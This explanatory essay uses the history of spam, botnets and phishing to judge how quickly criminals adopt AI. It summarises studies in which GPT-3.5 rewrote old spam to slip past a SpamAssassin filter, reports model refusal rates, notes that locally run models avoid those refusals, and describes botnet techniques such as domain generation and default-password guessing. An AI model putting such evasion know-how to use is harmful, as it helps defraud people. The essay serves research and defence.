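# How fast attackers adopt new tools: spam, botnets, phishing and propaganda as evidence on AI misuse

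## Sophistication, adoption lag and uplift

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computers or running covert propaganda. Researchers had discussed it for years before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the worry reached politicians and the general public. ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system that writes text on request. Fraudsters and propagandists work largely through text, so a tool that writes fluently at almost no cost is of obvious interest to them. Researchers broadly agree that attackers will use language models, but disagree about how soon this will make much difference.

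Some expect the difference almost at once. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a fairly moderate example, forecasts that between 2026 and 2028 criminals with little skill will use services in which AI sets up fake login pages, adapts published attack code and guides them through a computer they have broken into. The paper calls this "capability packaging" and does not predict that every petty criminal will become an advanced hacker.

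Others expect the effect to take years, or to be modest even then. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which uses data from the cybercrime underground up to the end of 2025, found that generative AI mostly replaced older habits, such as pasting in other people's code and looking up commands. People who could already program benefited most, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful.

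Under both positions, AI speeds up some of what attackers already do but doesn't turn novices into experts. The disagreement is about how much difference the speed makes. Saving time on writing messages and code should soon produce more victims if that time is attackers' main constraint, but few more if the main constraint is something else, such as laundering the money.

Attackers took up bulk email in the 1990s and networks of hijacked computers in the 2000s. Enough time has passed to see what followed and use it to test expectations about AI misuse, but interpreting that record requires some agreement about what to measure.

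### Uplift and the four dates

Uplift is the extra harm that attackers can do with a tool, compared with what they could do without it. A language model that explains how to run a romance scam gives no uplift if a web search explains it just as well. A tool's uplift can also vary within an attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts went through network intrusions step by step, and their answers changed with the step. For gaining higher privileges on a system after breaking in, the argument against uplift was that success depends mostly on how the defender has set the system up. The argument for it was that most smaller firms set theirs up badly, and that AI could at least save time. For moving from one machine to the next, the experts thought AI might help weaker attackers more than strong ones.

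Establishing when uplift arrived requires four dates. The table shows them for a hypothetical program that forges supplier invoices.

| Date | What it marks | Invented example | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap availability | Anyone can get the tool for little or no money | January 2015 | 0 |
| First documented use | Somebody catches an attacker using it | June 2015 | 5 |
| Common use | At least half of measured campaigns use it or, where nobody knows the share, criminals routinely sell it as a service | January 2018 | 36 |
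| Measured harm | Losses or other damage show a rise | January 2019 | 48 |

The adoption lag runs from cheap availability to common use, which took 36 months in this case. Counting from first documented use to common use gives 31 months. The same facts could also support different forecasts, since a forecaster who predicted criminal use within a year could cite June 2015, and one who predicted four quiet years could cite the loss figures. The lag also depends on how common use is defined. Criminals may routinely sell a tool long before half of all campaigns use it, so a case dated by sales will tend to show a shorter lag than one dated by share of campaigns.

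The same problem appears in real data. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts fraud discussions on Dread, a darknet forum, into six stages of the criminal's work. AI vocabulary first appeared before ChatGPT's release in the stages that concern capabilities and techniques, 18 months after it in the stage of carrying out a fraud, and 27 months after it in the stage of extracting the money. The measured lag therefore ranges from negative to more than two years, depending on the stage. These dates also record when forum users discussed AI, which may be before or well after they used it.

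### Why "sophisticated" is a poor yardstick

Company statements and news reports usually discuss sophistication rather than uplift. Sophistication here means how much skill, tailoring and technical novelty a campaign shows. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, give good reasons not to treat rising sophistication as a sign that a new tool is working.

In October 2015 intruders stole customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider, which told the public that the criminals were very smart and their attacks ever more sophisticated. The intruders turned out to be teenagers using SQL injection, a technique older than they were, which involves entering database commands into a website's input so that the site runs them. The data protection regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security. In 2019 a Labour Party official used the word "sophisticated"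 for a flood of junk traffic of a kind that anyone could buy for a few pounds. Police and a judge used it to describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who had copied a gift voucher website, bought Google adverts so that the copy appeared above the original, and made £6,000 before he took it down.

Almost everyone involved gains from exaggerating how sophisticated an attack was. The victim firm looks less negligent in court and in the press, and its IT department can argue for a bigger budget. Police have an explanation when they catch nobody and get more credit when they catch someone. Security vendors can use frightening attacks to sell elaborate products, journalists get a novel story, and attackers impress their peers. Collier and Clayton also attribute some of the exaggeration to inexperience. They say many people who call attacks sophisticated have seen very little cybercrime and cannot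 tell that a method is common.

The standard for what counts as sophisticated also changes. Courts in the United States judged 2.9% of frauds sophisticated in 2005 and 11.7% in 2013. Legal scholarship cited by Collier and Clayton attributes the rise to a lower standard, since technology had made once-difficult methods easy. Beginners now routinely direct a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control, which took expertise ten or twenty years ago. A chart of sophistication over time therefore partly reflects changes in how people judge it.

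The biggest problem with using sophistication to measure uplift is that skill and harm can move in opposite directions. One capable person who gets past a technical barrier can usually lower it for everyone else by selling a tool or posting the code. When Collier and Clayton wrote, kits for phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party to steal credentials or money) had barely changed in 15 years, and fraudsters were still using them. A surge in dull, machine-written fraud would count as large uplift even though it involved no sophistication.

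Their case rests on examples and reasoning about incentives. They did not count how often the label misleads, and they accept that some attacks deserve it, such as Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. They found that the technical basis of cybercrime had changed little in a decade, but they wrote before ChatGPT, so this finding does not show what effect generative AI has had.

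### The S-shaped curve

Even a widely used tool starts with a few users. The standard account of how adoption spreads comes from *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003; first edition 1962). The share of a population that has adopted an innovation tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-adopters remain.

Rogers sorts adopters into five groups by when they adopt an innovation. The innovators, the first 2.5%, tolerate uncertainty and like to try things. Early adopters, the next 13.5%, are more selective, and others follow their opinions. The early majority (34%) spreads the word, and the late majority (34%) waits for more evidence or social pressure. The laggards (16%) distrust anything that disrupts their routine.

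These percentages come from a bell curve. If most people adopt around some middle date and few adopt very early or very late, the number of new adopters each month traces a bell, and the running total traces an S. Stanford's *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)* describes the bell as the derivative of the S. Rogers divides the bell at two standard deviations before the average adoption date, one before it, the average itself, and one after it. The cumulative shares at those points are 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

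Suppose the standard deviation is one year, and 2.5% of campaigns use the tool two years after it became cheap. On the curve, the share then reaches 16% after another year and 50%, the threshold for common use, a year after that. An observer at the two-year mark would see very little use. A tool that will never catch on would look much the same at that point, and the observer could not use the curve to distinguish them.

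*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies Rogers's theory to cybercrime forums and treats the shares as indicative only. In Rogers's scheme, the speed of adoption depends on how potential users perceive five things: a tool's advantage over what they already have, its fit with their needs, how hard it is to use, whether they can try it out, and whether they can see it working for others. Criminals have particular trouble seeing a tool work for others, because they work in secret and have little reason to trust one another. The Open University notes that some critics think Rogers reduces adoption to rather simple decisions. Cybercrime gives that criticism some support, because when the seller of a fraud kit adds a feature, every customer gets it on the same day without deciding anything, and the adoption curve should then climb in jumps.

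### Cybercrime as a start-up business

Rogers's curve describes who adopts and when, but reveals little about whether adoption is profitable. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) starts with profit and treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. (Collier and Clayton are both among its authors, so the two papers are not independent evidence.) Its framework has six parts: the preconditions for a crime, the barriers to entry for newcomers, the paths by which the crime can scale, the bottlenecks that block those paths, the reasons defenders are weak, and saturation, the point at which more attacks bring little more profit because victims, attention or resources run short.

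Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, is a convenient example, and much of the detail here comes from Collier and Clayton. One precondition was a means of payment that banks could not reverse, which cryptocurrency provided. Writing the malware was a barrier to entry until developers began to rent out complete packages, with dashboards and storage for stolen data. Renting also allowed attacks to scale, since one developer could equip many gangs. The next bottleneck was that victims who were willing to pay struggled to use Bitcoin, and gangs ended up running customer service for them. Defenders were weak because almost every system has some flaw. Backups threatened to limit profits, so gangs also began to steal the data and threaten to publish it.

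Unlike ordinary founders, cybercriminals cannot raise outside investment, so they must pay for new tools out of current profits. The blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes this as running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". One would expect them to adopt a cheap chatbot quickly and to hesitate over anything that needs a long and costly build.

The framework also makes the dispute over AI more precise. A language model might lower a barrier to entry for a fraudster who writes poor English, but it does much less for a gang limited by its supply of bank accounts for moving stolen money. Where a crime has already saturated its pool of victims, wide adoption may not increase harm. Anderson and colleagues suggest that their approach may help predict which new crimes will succeed. Their blog names ransomware as a development it could pick out, but ransomware was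 already a large problem in 2021, so the example shows only that the approach fits a known success well.

### What the evidence can and cannot date

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate three questions that people often conflate when arguing about AI misuse. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful thing even once. Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does so compared with the alternatives. Observed use is whether anybody does it in practice. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and policymakers took notice. The exercise established plausibility, but nobody had checked how far the students would have got with Google. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear-cut results.

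Experiments mostly address performance. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested fourteen language models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used sequences of twelve prompts to request help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, and graded 20,088 responses on six-point scales. Of these responses, 67.5% gave no more information than a basic web search would, and 7.5% gave detailed guidance. The remaining quarter scored one grade above the search baseline because they organised the material more efficiently. Only 5.6% of responses contained ready-to-use attack materials, though the figure was 22.5% for models without safety training.

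Mai and colleagues conclude that uplift from information is minimal unless attackers try hard to get round the safeguards. This is decent evidence against the idea that chatbots teach people to be fraudsters. It bears less on the near-term view, which mainly concerns how fast and how much criminals can do of what they already know how to do. The tests covered only text, and models have improved since.

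Ethics also limits experiments. Researchers can send test messages, as one team did when it wrote to 7,132 American state legislators and found that AI-written letters drew replies only slightly less often than letters written by people. But researchers cannot give a propaganda agency a new model and observe what it does. Experiments can therefore suggest that a tool is ready for attackers, but they cannot show when attackers adopt it.

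Detected campaigns can show when attackers adopt a tool, but the evidence is biased. Campaigns that escaped detection may differ in kind, perhaps because their operators were more careful. Goldstein and Sastry relay a warning that collecting more public cases can worsen this bias when the hidden cases are unlike the public ones. AI use is also hard to identify, since machine-written text carries no label, and Mai and colleagues observe that incident reports rarely specify which model the attackers used. The first documented use is therefore only the latest possible date for the real first use, which may have come much earlier.

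Platform takedowns, in which a company removes accounts and often publishes its reasons, draw on inside data. An AI company can read the requests that a propagandist typed. But it cannot see what people do with models they download and run themselves, it may be unable to tell whether a text is malicious without knowing where it ended up, and it chooses what to publish. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* relies on OpenAI's finding that malicious users mostly speed up their existing methods, but that finding covers only the users OpenAI caught on its own services. A jump in takedowns may only mean that the company hired more investigators.

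Forum posts show criminals' interest and doubts at first hand, but Dupont and colleagues list three weaknesses in their own data. Two of them hide real use: automated searches miss relevant threads, especially where slang is obscure, and people with a profitable method have every reason to keep it to themselves. The third makes use look more common than it is, because some posters are undercover analysts keeping up a criminal persona. Advertisements also mislead, because sellers say their tools work in order to sell them.

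Crime reports are the main source for the fourth date, the rise in harm, but they are the source least connected to any particular tool. Police forces may act only when losses pass a set threshold, and Collier and Clayton point out that this encourages victims to count their costs generously. Many victims never report at all. Totals can rise because reporting became easier or a threshold changed. Even a real rise may have nothing to do with the new tool, and the reports seldom show whether it does, because victims usually know how much they lost but not how the criminals did it.

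## Spam, from bulk advertisements to machine-written text

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, usually advertising. Spammers and mail providers have been adapting to each other's tools for about three decades. Researchers have measured how much spam text now comes from language models more carefully than they have for most other crimes.

In April 1994, in a famous early case of spam, the American immigration lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised help with the US green card lottery in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a worldwide network of online forums. Posting cost them almost nothing, but it wasted the time of readers with no interest in green cards.

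*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) observes that bulk email marketing appeared very soon after email itself, because one more message costs so little that a campaign can profit even if hardly anyone responds. By the paper's figures, a million advertisements sent by post cost at least $250,000 and bring about 21,500 replies, or roughly $12 per reply. Spammers can profit from a tiny fraction of that response.

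Attackers therefore adopted bulk email almost immediately. The record from after mail providers began to fight back is more useful for judging AI.

### The contest with filters

Early filters blocked messages that contained particular words or came from particular senders. From about 2002 many providers and users moved to Bayesian filters, which use the words in a message to calculate how likely it is to be spam. These filters learn from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Suppose the name of a drug appears in 10% of the spam and 0.1% of the legitimate mail. Finding that name in a new message multiplies the odds that it is spam by 100, which turns even odds into 100 to 1. Other words also raise or lower the odds, so a message that mentions the drug alongside a colleague's name and a meeting room may still get through.

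Spammers responded by misspelling the incriminating words. A filter with no record of "V1agra" does not count it as evidence of spam. The trick works until users report a few such messages. Honest writers hardly ever put a digit in the middle of a drug's name, so the misspelling then becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling was.

In 2006 many spammers moved their sales pitches into image files, which left word-based filters almost no words to count. They also added random specks so that no two files were identical. Image spam spread quickly that year but had largely faded by the end of 2007, rather than levelling off as an S-shaped curve does, so whatever uplift it gave was temporary. Defenders had adapted their filters to such images, and image files were much larger than text, which probably limited how many each hijacked computer could send.

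Two other changes lasted longer, and Kanich and colleagues trace both to pressure from defenders. Blacklists of known spam-sending addresses pushed spammers to relay their messages through hijacked computers with clean records, which led to modern botnets. Content filters pushed them to build software that made every message different, and to send even more messages. By 2008, one estimate put spam at over 120 billion messages a day. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the contest had changed how spammers deliver spam but had not changed the spam problem very much.

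Spammers vary their messages because a mail provider can compare what arrives in many inboxes. *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024) describes a common defence, looking for a large number of identical emails that arrive within a short time. Storm, a botnet that spread by emailing people links to its own malware, could already evade this defence in 2008. Each hijacked computer received a message template, a list of addresses and "dictionaries" of subject lines and other fragments, and assembled a unique message for every recipient. Spammers had automated variation 14 years before ChatGPT, though only by combining prepared fragments.

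### What spam earns

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, and in 2008 most claims about their income were anecdotal. An IBM employee had said that spam from the Storm botnet alone brought in "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues knew of no public data that could confirm or refute this, so they measured sales from inside the botnet.

Storm passed its orders through hijacked machines that served as relays. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as relays, and altered some of the orders that passed through them. The spam still went to the same people, but its links now led to the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors could browse and fill a basket. When they clicked to pay, the site returned an error, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale. They excluded visits from automated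 crawlers, many of which belonged to security companies and other researchers.

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, with these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the copied shop | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

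That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 shopping baskets came to $2,731.88, a little under $100 each. Filters accounted for much of the low response. When the researchers had Storm send the same spam to test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. The United States had the lowest response rate of any country they compared. The researchers attributed differences between countries mainly to the quality of filtering and users' knowledge of spam, because people in most countries responded in similar proportions to quite different offers.

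The researchers had handled only about 1.5% of Storm's machines. Scaled up to the full botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, and roughly $3.5 million a year if it had run without a break. They stress that this is a single data point and warn other researchers against reusing their rates. The true income might also have been lower, because some attempted purchases could have failed at the payment stage.

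Even $3.5 million a year would not have covered the cost of delivery if anecdotal reports of the going rate, just under $80 per million messages, are right. Sending the campaign's messages at that rate would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what they earned. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid no one for delivery. They support this by noting that the same address lists turned up in the pharmacy spam and in the messages that spread Storm. They inferred that profitable spam needed a complete in-house team, since outside delivery was still too expensive.

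Four years later, *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) described a shift from independent spammers with their own online stores to a specialised industry of merchants, botnet operators who distribute the mail, and spammers who act as advertisers. In Anderson and colleagues' terms, this specialisation lowers a barrier to entry, much as rented ransomware does.

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants gross about $200 million, a ratio of around 100 to 1. The cost covers only the United States but the revenue is worldwide, so the global ratio is presumably higher. Their cost estimate is also lower than the $50 billion that other writers often cite.

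Given this ratio, spammers' profits alone are a poor measure of the uplift from a new tool. Most of the cost of spam falls on people who never buy anything, so a tool could add a great deal of harm while barely improving profits. If a tool instead raised sales without raising volume, spammers would be richer and most people would notice no difference.

### How much spam language models write

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of how far spammers have adopted large language models (LLMs). Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

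The researchers used detectors to identify machine-written emails. They assumed that people wrote practically all email before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they estimated each detector's false positive rate from the share of earlier emails it flagged. To measure how often a detector missed machine-written text, they tested it on a varied set of emails generated with language models.

The team calibrated three detection methods in this way and ran them on the full collection. Each showed a steady rise in model-written text after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. Using the most precise method, the team estimated that models wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025. The estimate was at least 14% for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier by email to get an employee to send money.

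Machine-written text thus passed half of the spam researchers measure, the threshold for common use, about 29 months after ChatGPT became available. Spammers did not switch immediately, but that is a short time for people who already had working templates.

Detector error could push the estimates either way, and the arithmetic shows when each error matters. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written emails, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is then

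*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so that *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector catches 75% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human-written text. If it flags 30% of a month's spam, the true machine-written share is (30 − 5)/(75 − 5), or about 36%, so the raw figure is too low. If models wrote only 2% of the spam, the same detector would flag 6.4%, more than three times the true share. False alarms outnumber misses when AI use is rare, and the reverse is true once it is common. This is one reason to take "at least 51%" seriously as a lower bound.

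*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares one detector's raw count of AI text on web pages with an estimate that corrects for the detector's errors and the make-up of the sample. For the period before commercial language models, the raw count was substantially higher than the corrected one. A chart of uncorrected counts can therefore show plenty of AI text at a time when there was very little.

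Some biases may remain after calibration. The false positive rate comes from 2022, and human-written email may have changed since. If spammers who write their own messages began to copy the smoother style of chatbots, for example, the estimate would be too high. The test emails came from researchers' own prompts, and spammers may use other models or instructions that are harder to detect, which would make the estimate too low. Language models were on sale before ChatGPT, and if any spammers used them, the baseline was slightly too high and later estimates slightly too low.

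The study's sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so it undercounts machine-written messages if they slip past filters more easily. The 51% is also a share of emails, not of spammers, so a few large operators who switched to language models could account for most of the rise.

The researchers had to infer from the emails what attackers wanted from the models. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the machine-written messages were more formal, with fewer grammatical errors and more elaborate language. They were no more urgent than human-written ones, even though urgency is a standard way to rush a victim. Some of the spam consisted of reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement to see which does better.

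In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said attackers were mainly using AI to get past spam filters and reduce errors. Reworded copies fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the sender were testing which wording sold best. Most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and cleaner grammar may be either more or less useful to attackers who write in other languages.

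More recent figures cover phishing, and they differ widely. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) draws on phishing emails that got past filters and that users of the company's security training reported. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, AI-generated content made up less than 5% of these emails in the first 11 months of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. KnowBe4, a competing training company, found some use of AI in 80% of phishing campaigns in 2024 and 84% in 2025, according to ThreatCluster, a security news site.

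For most of 2025, one company's figure was at least 16 times the other's. The two companies measured different things. KnowBe4 includes any use of AI in a campaign, while Hoxhunt relied on signs such as descriptive comments in an email's code, which a careful attacker can delete. Hoxhunt also sees only emails that got past the filters. The December jump in its figure looks more like a popular phishing kit or a few big senders switching to AI than thousands of attackers switching separately, though a change in what the signs pick up could also produce such a jump. Both companies sell protection against phishing. Neither series shows whether the share of machine-written spam has kept rising since April 2025.

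### What a fresh message costs

Storm's templates shuffled fragments but did not change the sentences around them. A language model can rewrite the whole message. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested whether this helps spam get past a filter. They took old spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. Then they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rephrase it to sound less aggressive and less like spam, and ran the new versions through the filter.

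SpamAssassin classified 101 of 137 rewritten messages (73.7%) as legitimate. Replacing suspicious words with milder ones, which is closer to what spammers did when they relied on misspellings, got none of 189 messages through. But the researchers had removed most of the headers, the lines that record where an email came from and how it travelled. With the original headers in place, rewriting got only 107 of 1,135 messages (9.4%) through. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and the filter ran on its default settings.

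The gap between 73.7% and 9.4% reflects how much filtering doesn't depend on a message's wording. Better writing doesn't help if the receiving server refuses the sender, an obstacle Storm also faced. Of the hijacked machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blacklist at some point. Among those listed only after they received their orders, the median wait was an hour and a half.

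Rewriting also costs money. Josten and Weis paid $2.45 for 1,443 messages, or about 0.17 cents each, and call the method highly cost-effective. At that rate, a million messages would cost about $1,700, while Storm's pharmacy campaign earned $7.86 per million messages sent. Rewriting the message for every recipient would have cost its operators about $590,000, compared with $2,732 in pill sales.

Spammers can avoid most of this expense by sending each version to many people. Josten and Weis note that one spam email typically goes to thousands of addresses. The table gives the cost of rewriting per million messages sent, at their 2024 price and at two hypothetical lower prices.

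| Recipients per version | 0.17 cents per rewrite | One tenth of that | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,700 | $170 | $17 |
| 100 | $17 | $1.70 | $0.17 |
| 1,000 | $1.70 | $0.17 | $0.02 |
| 10,000 | $0.17 | $0.02 | under $0.01 |

At the 2024 price, rewriting costs less than Storm's revenue once each version goes to more than about 216 people. Kanich and colleagues put the commission on such sales at 40 to 50%, so a spammer working on commission would need roughly 430 to 540 recipients per version. These numbers are small in a campaign of millions. Inflation between 2008 and 2024 would raise the $7.86 to around $11, which makes little difference.

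Prices for models of a given quality have fallen since 2024, but it would take a very large fall to make a new message for every recipient profitable. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If one rewrite uses about 1,000 tokens, a million rewrites use a billion, and Storm's revenue per million emails would cover them only at less than one cent per million tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, they would cost $100, somewhat more than spammers reportedly paid to deliver a million emails in 2008.

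Safeguards add a little more to the cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 20–25% of the requests, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, blocked nearly 95%. A spammer who runs a downloaded model on his own or stolen machines can largely avoid both the refusals and the fees.

Unique text for every message would pay for itself at the 2024 price only if it raised revenue per message about 216 times. That is conceivable, since almost nothing reached a Gmail inbox in 2008. But a version sent to a thousand people has the same fluent prose and costs a thousandth as much per message. Unique text adds only protection against filters that spot repeated messages, and conventional templates can provide some of that by changing the subject line and other details. The economics therefore favour a few hundred or a few thousand machine-written versions per campaign, which fits the reworded copies in Barracuda's data.

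Cost explains much less about business email compromise. A single successful message can bring in thousands of dollars, so attackers could easily afford 0.17 cents to have a model write each email from scratch. Yet in April 2025 their estimated use of AI was little more than a quarter of the spammers'. They probably gain less from it, because they send few messages and so have less need to vary them, and a person can write a short note asking for a wire transfer in a minute. Barracuda similarly suggests that this kind of fraud depends on precision. Machine-written text spread fastest where attackers needed text in bulk, even though each message was worth almost nothing.

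None of this shows that spam has become more harmful. Hao and colleagues estimated who wrote the emails but did not measure how many people clicked or paid. A sharp rise in harm might have shown up in the volume of phishing, which also arrives largely by email. In its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*, APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of about 1%. It counted 1,069,681 in the second quarter of 2026, about 5% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025, although June 2026 was the busiest month since April 2023.

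These totals are a rough guide at best, because they count reported phishing websites and leave out ordinary advertising spam and the money victims lost. The group's separate tally of email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 the next quarter. Some mail systems had been blocking users from forwarding suspicious messages to the group, so part of that swing may come from changes in reporting. It is fairly clear when machine-written spam became common, but nobody has yet measured an accompanying rise in harm.

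## Botnets, from Storm to Mirai and after

A botnet's operator has to send orders to thousands of hijacked computers without showing defenders where the orders come from. Botnet designs differ mainly in how they solve this problem. Botnets are useful for studying adoption lag because researchers can take the malware apart and see which design an operator chose.

### From one server to none

The earliest widely known malicious bots, from 1998, took orders through Internet Relay Chat, a system of online chat rooms. Each infected computer joined a room on a server that the operator controlled and obeyed the commands he posted there. This method was quick and easy to copy. Grizzard, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Peer-to-Peer Botnets* that plenty of source code was available and many botnet authors reused it.

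The server was the weak point, because taking it offline cut off orders to every infected computer at once. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) describes the standard defence, in which researchers capture a copy of the malware, use the information in it to join the chat room, identify the server, and get the police or someone else to shut it down.

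Storm, the botnet behind the pharmacy spam of 2008, was built to survive the loss of its control servers. Its infected computers joined Overnet, a file-sharing network with no central server, whose members jointly store a searchable directory. Each computer calculated a search key from the date and a random number between 0 and 31. The operators calculated the same 32 keys and published entries under them in advance. An entry led the computer to a control server, which sent it spam templates or told it to attack a website. If the operators lost a control server, they could replace it by publishing a new entry.

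The directory had its own weakness, because anyone could publish in it. When Holz and colleagues flooded one of Storm's keys with junk entries, the real ones nearly disappeared from ordinary search results within minutes. A search that queried every member of the network could still find them, and they returned to ordinary results when the flooding stopped. In October 2007 the operators began moving Storm to a private, encrypted network, which made the botnet easier to count because every member of the new network was infected. The researchers found between 5,000 and 40,000 machines online at any one time that winter.

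Wang, Sparks and Zou list four botnets that used some form of peer-to-peer control before Storm, including Slapper, which appeared in 2002. Gnutella, the first fully decentralised file-sharing protocol, dates from March 2000. After Gnutella, attackers thus took about two and a half years to try peer-to-peer control and almost seven to build a famous botnet, Storm, with it.

Grizzard and colleagues predicted in 2007 that peer-to-peer botnets might overtake centralised ones, but other operators were slow to follow Storm. Dark Reading's *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after* gives a security company's ranking from when Storm was the largest botnet, with 230,000 machines active each day. The next two, with 40,000 and 24,000, still used a chat server and a web server respectively. Storm had 78% of the machines in the top three, but it was the only one of them that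 used peer-to-peer control. Some later botnets also used it, including ZeroAccess, which made money from fake clicks on advertisements. But Mirai, the most notorious botnet of 2016, used central servers.

### Addresses that change every day

An operator can also keep a central server but change its address repeatedly. Malware often finds its server through a domain name, so defenders blacklisted the names they discovered. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes how operators responded with domain generation algorithms. The malware and the operator run the same calculation and get the same long list of random-looking names. The operator registers a few of them, and the infected computers try names from the list until one works. Storm's daily search keys worked in much the same way.

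Conficker, a worm that began spreading through a flaw in Windows in November 2008, made the technique famous. Its early versions generated 250 domain names a day, few enough for defenders to register or block in advance. A version released in March 2009 generated 50,000 a day, all of which defenders had to cover. Each infected computer tried 500 of them, so the operators could reach about 1% of the machines that day by registering one name, and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) by registering 100.

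Srizbi, a spam botnet, used generated domain names as a backup before Conficker did. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, cites estimates that Srizbi had 400,000 machines and sent more than half of all botnet spam. Its operators needed the backup in November 2008, when internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers of several spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by about two thirds almost overnight. Security researchers registered the names that Srizbi's machines would try next, but they could not keep paying for new ones. When they stopped, the operators registered some names themselves and regained control of many machines within about two weeks of the shutdown.

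The shutdown probably prevented a good deal of spam, but by the spring of 2009 spam had returned to roughly its old level, largely through other botnets.

Generated domain names spread much further than peer-to-peer control had by Storm's time. In 2012 researchers wrote that operators had begun to use them. Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, reported "extensive adoption". DomainTools, a company that employed one of the study's authors, says the team reverse-engineered more than 43 malware families that used the technique. Neither source gives the share of all botnets that used it, so common use may have arrived at any point in the eight years after Conficker or, if the threshold is half of all botnets, not at all in that period.

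### Mirai and its copies

Mirai controlled its machines in an ordinary way, having them contact a fixed address at first and later a domain name. But it infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers rather than personal computers. Software companies had spent two decades making PCs harder to hijack, while the makers of these devices had largely neglected security.

Mirai infected devices by guessing their factory passwords. It scanned the internet for devices that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. BASHLITE, an earlier malware family, had done much the same with six usernames and 14 passwords, and the Carna botnet had used default passwords to take over 420,000 devices. Mirai had a longer list and a faster scanner than these predecessors.

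Antonakakis and colleagues traced Mirai's growth by recording its scans for new victims at 4.7 million unused internet addresses. On 1 August 2016 it infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. In September it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices. On 21 September it hit Krebs on Security, a journalist's blog about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of junk traffic per second, about twice the size of the largest attack that any named victim had previously disclosed.

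On 30 September 2016 Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum. Three weeks later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attack came from a botnet whose control servers were unconnected to those of the original. By the end of February 2017 researchers had found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, though they could not prove that each had a different operator. Liu and Wang (2018), in *Tracking Mirai variants*, analysed over 32,000 Mirai samples and noted that developers of variants kept adding new ways to infect devices.

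The table compares how quickly attackers took up peer-to-peer control and Mirai's code.

| | Peer-to-peer control | Mirai's source code |
|---|---|---|
| Available to anyone | March 2000 | 30 September 2016 |
| First documented use by attackers | 2002, after about 30 months | 21 October 2016, after three weeks |
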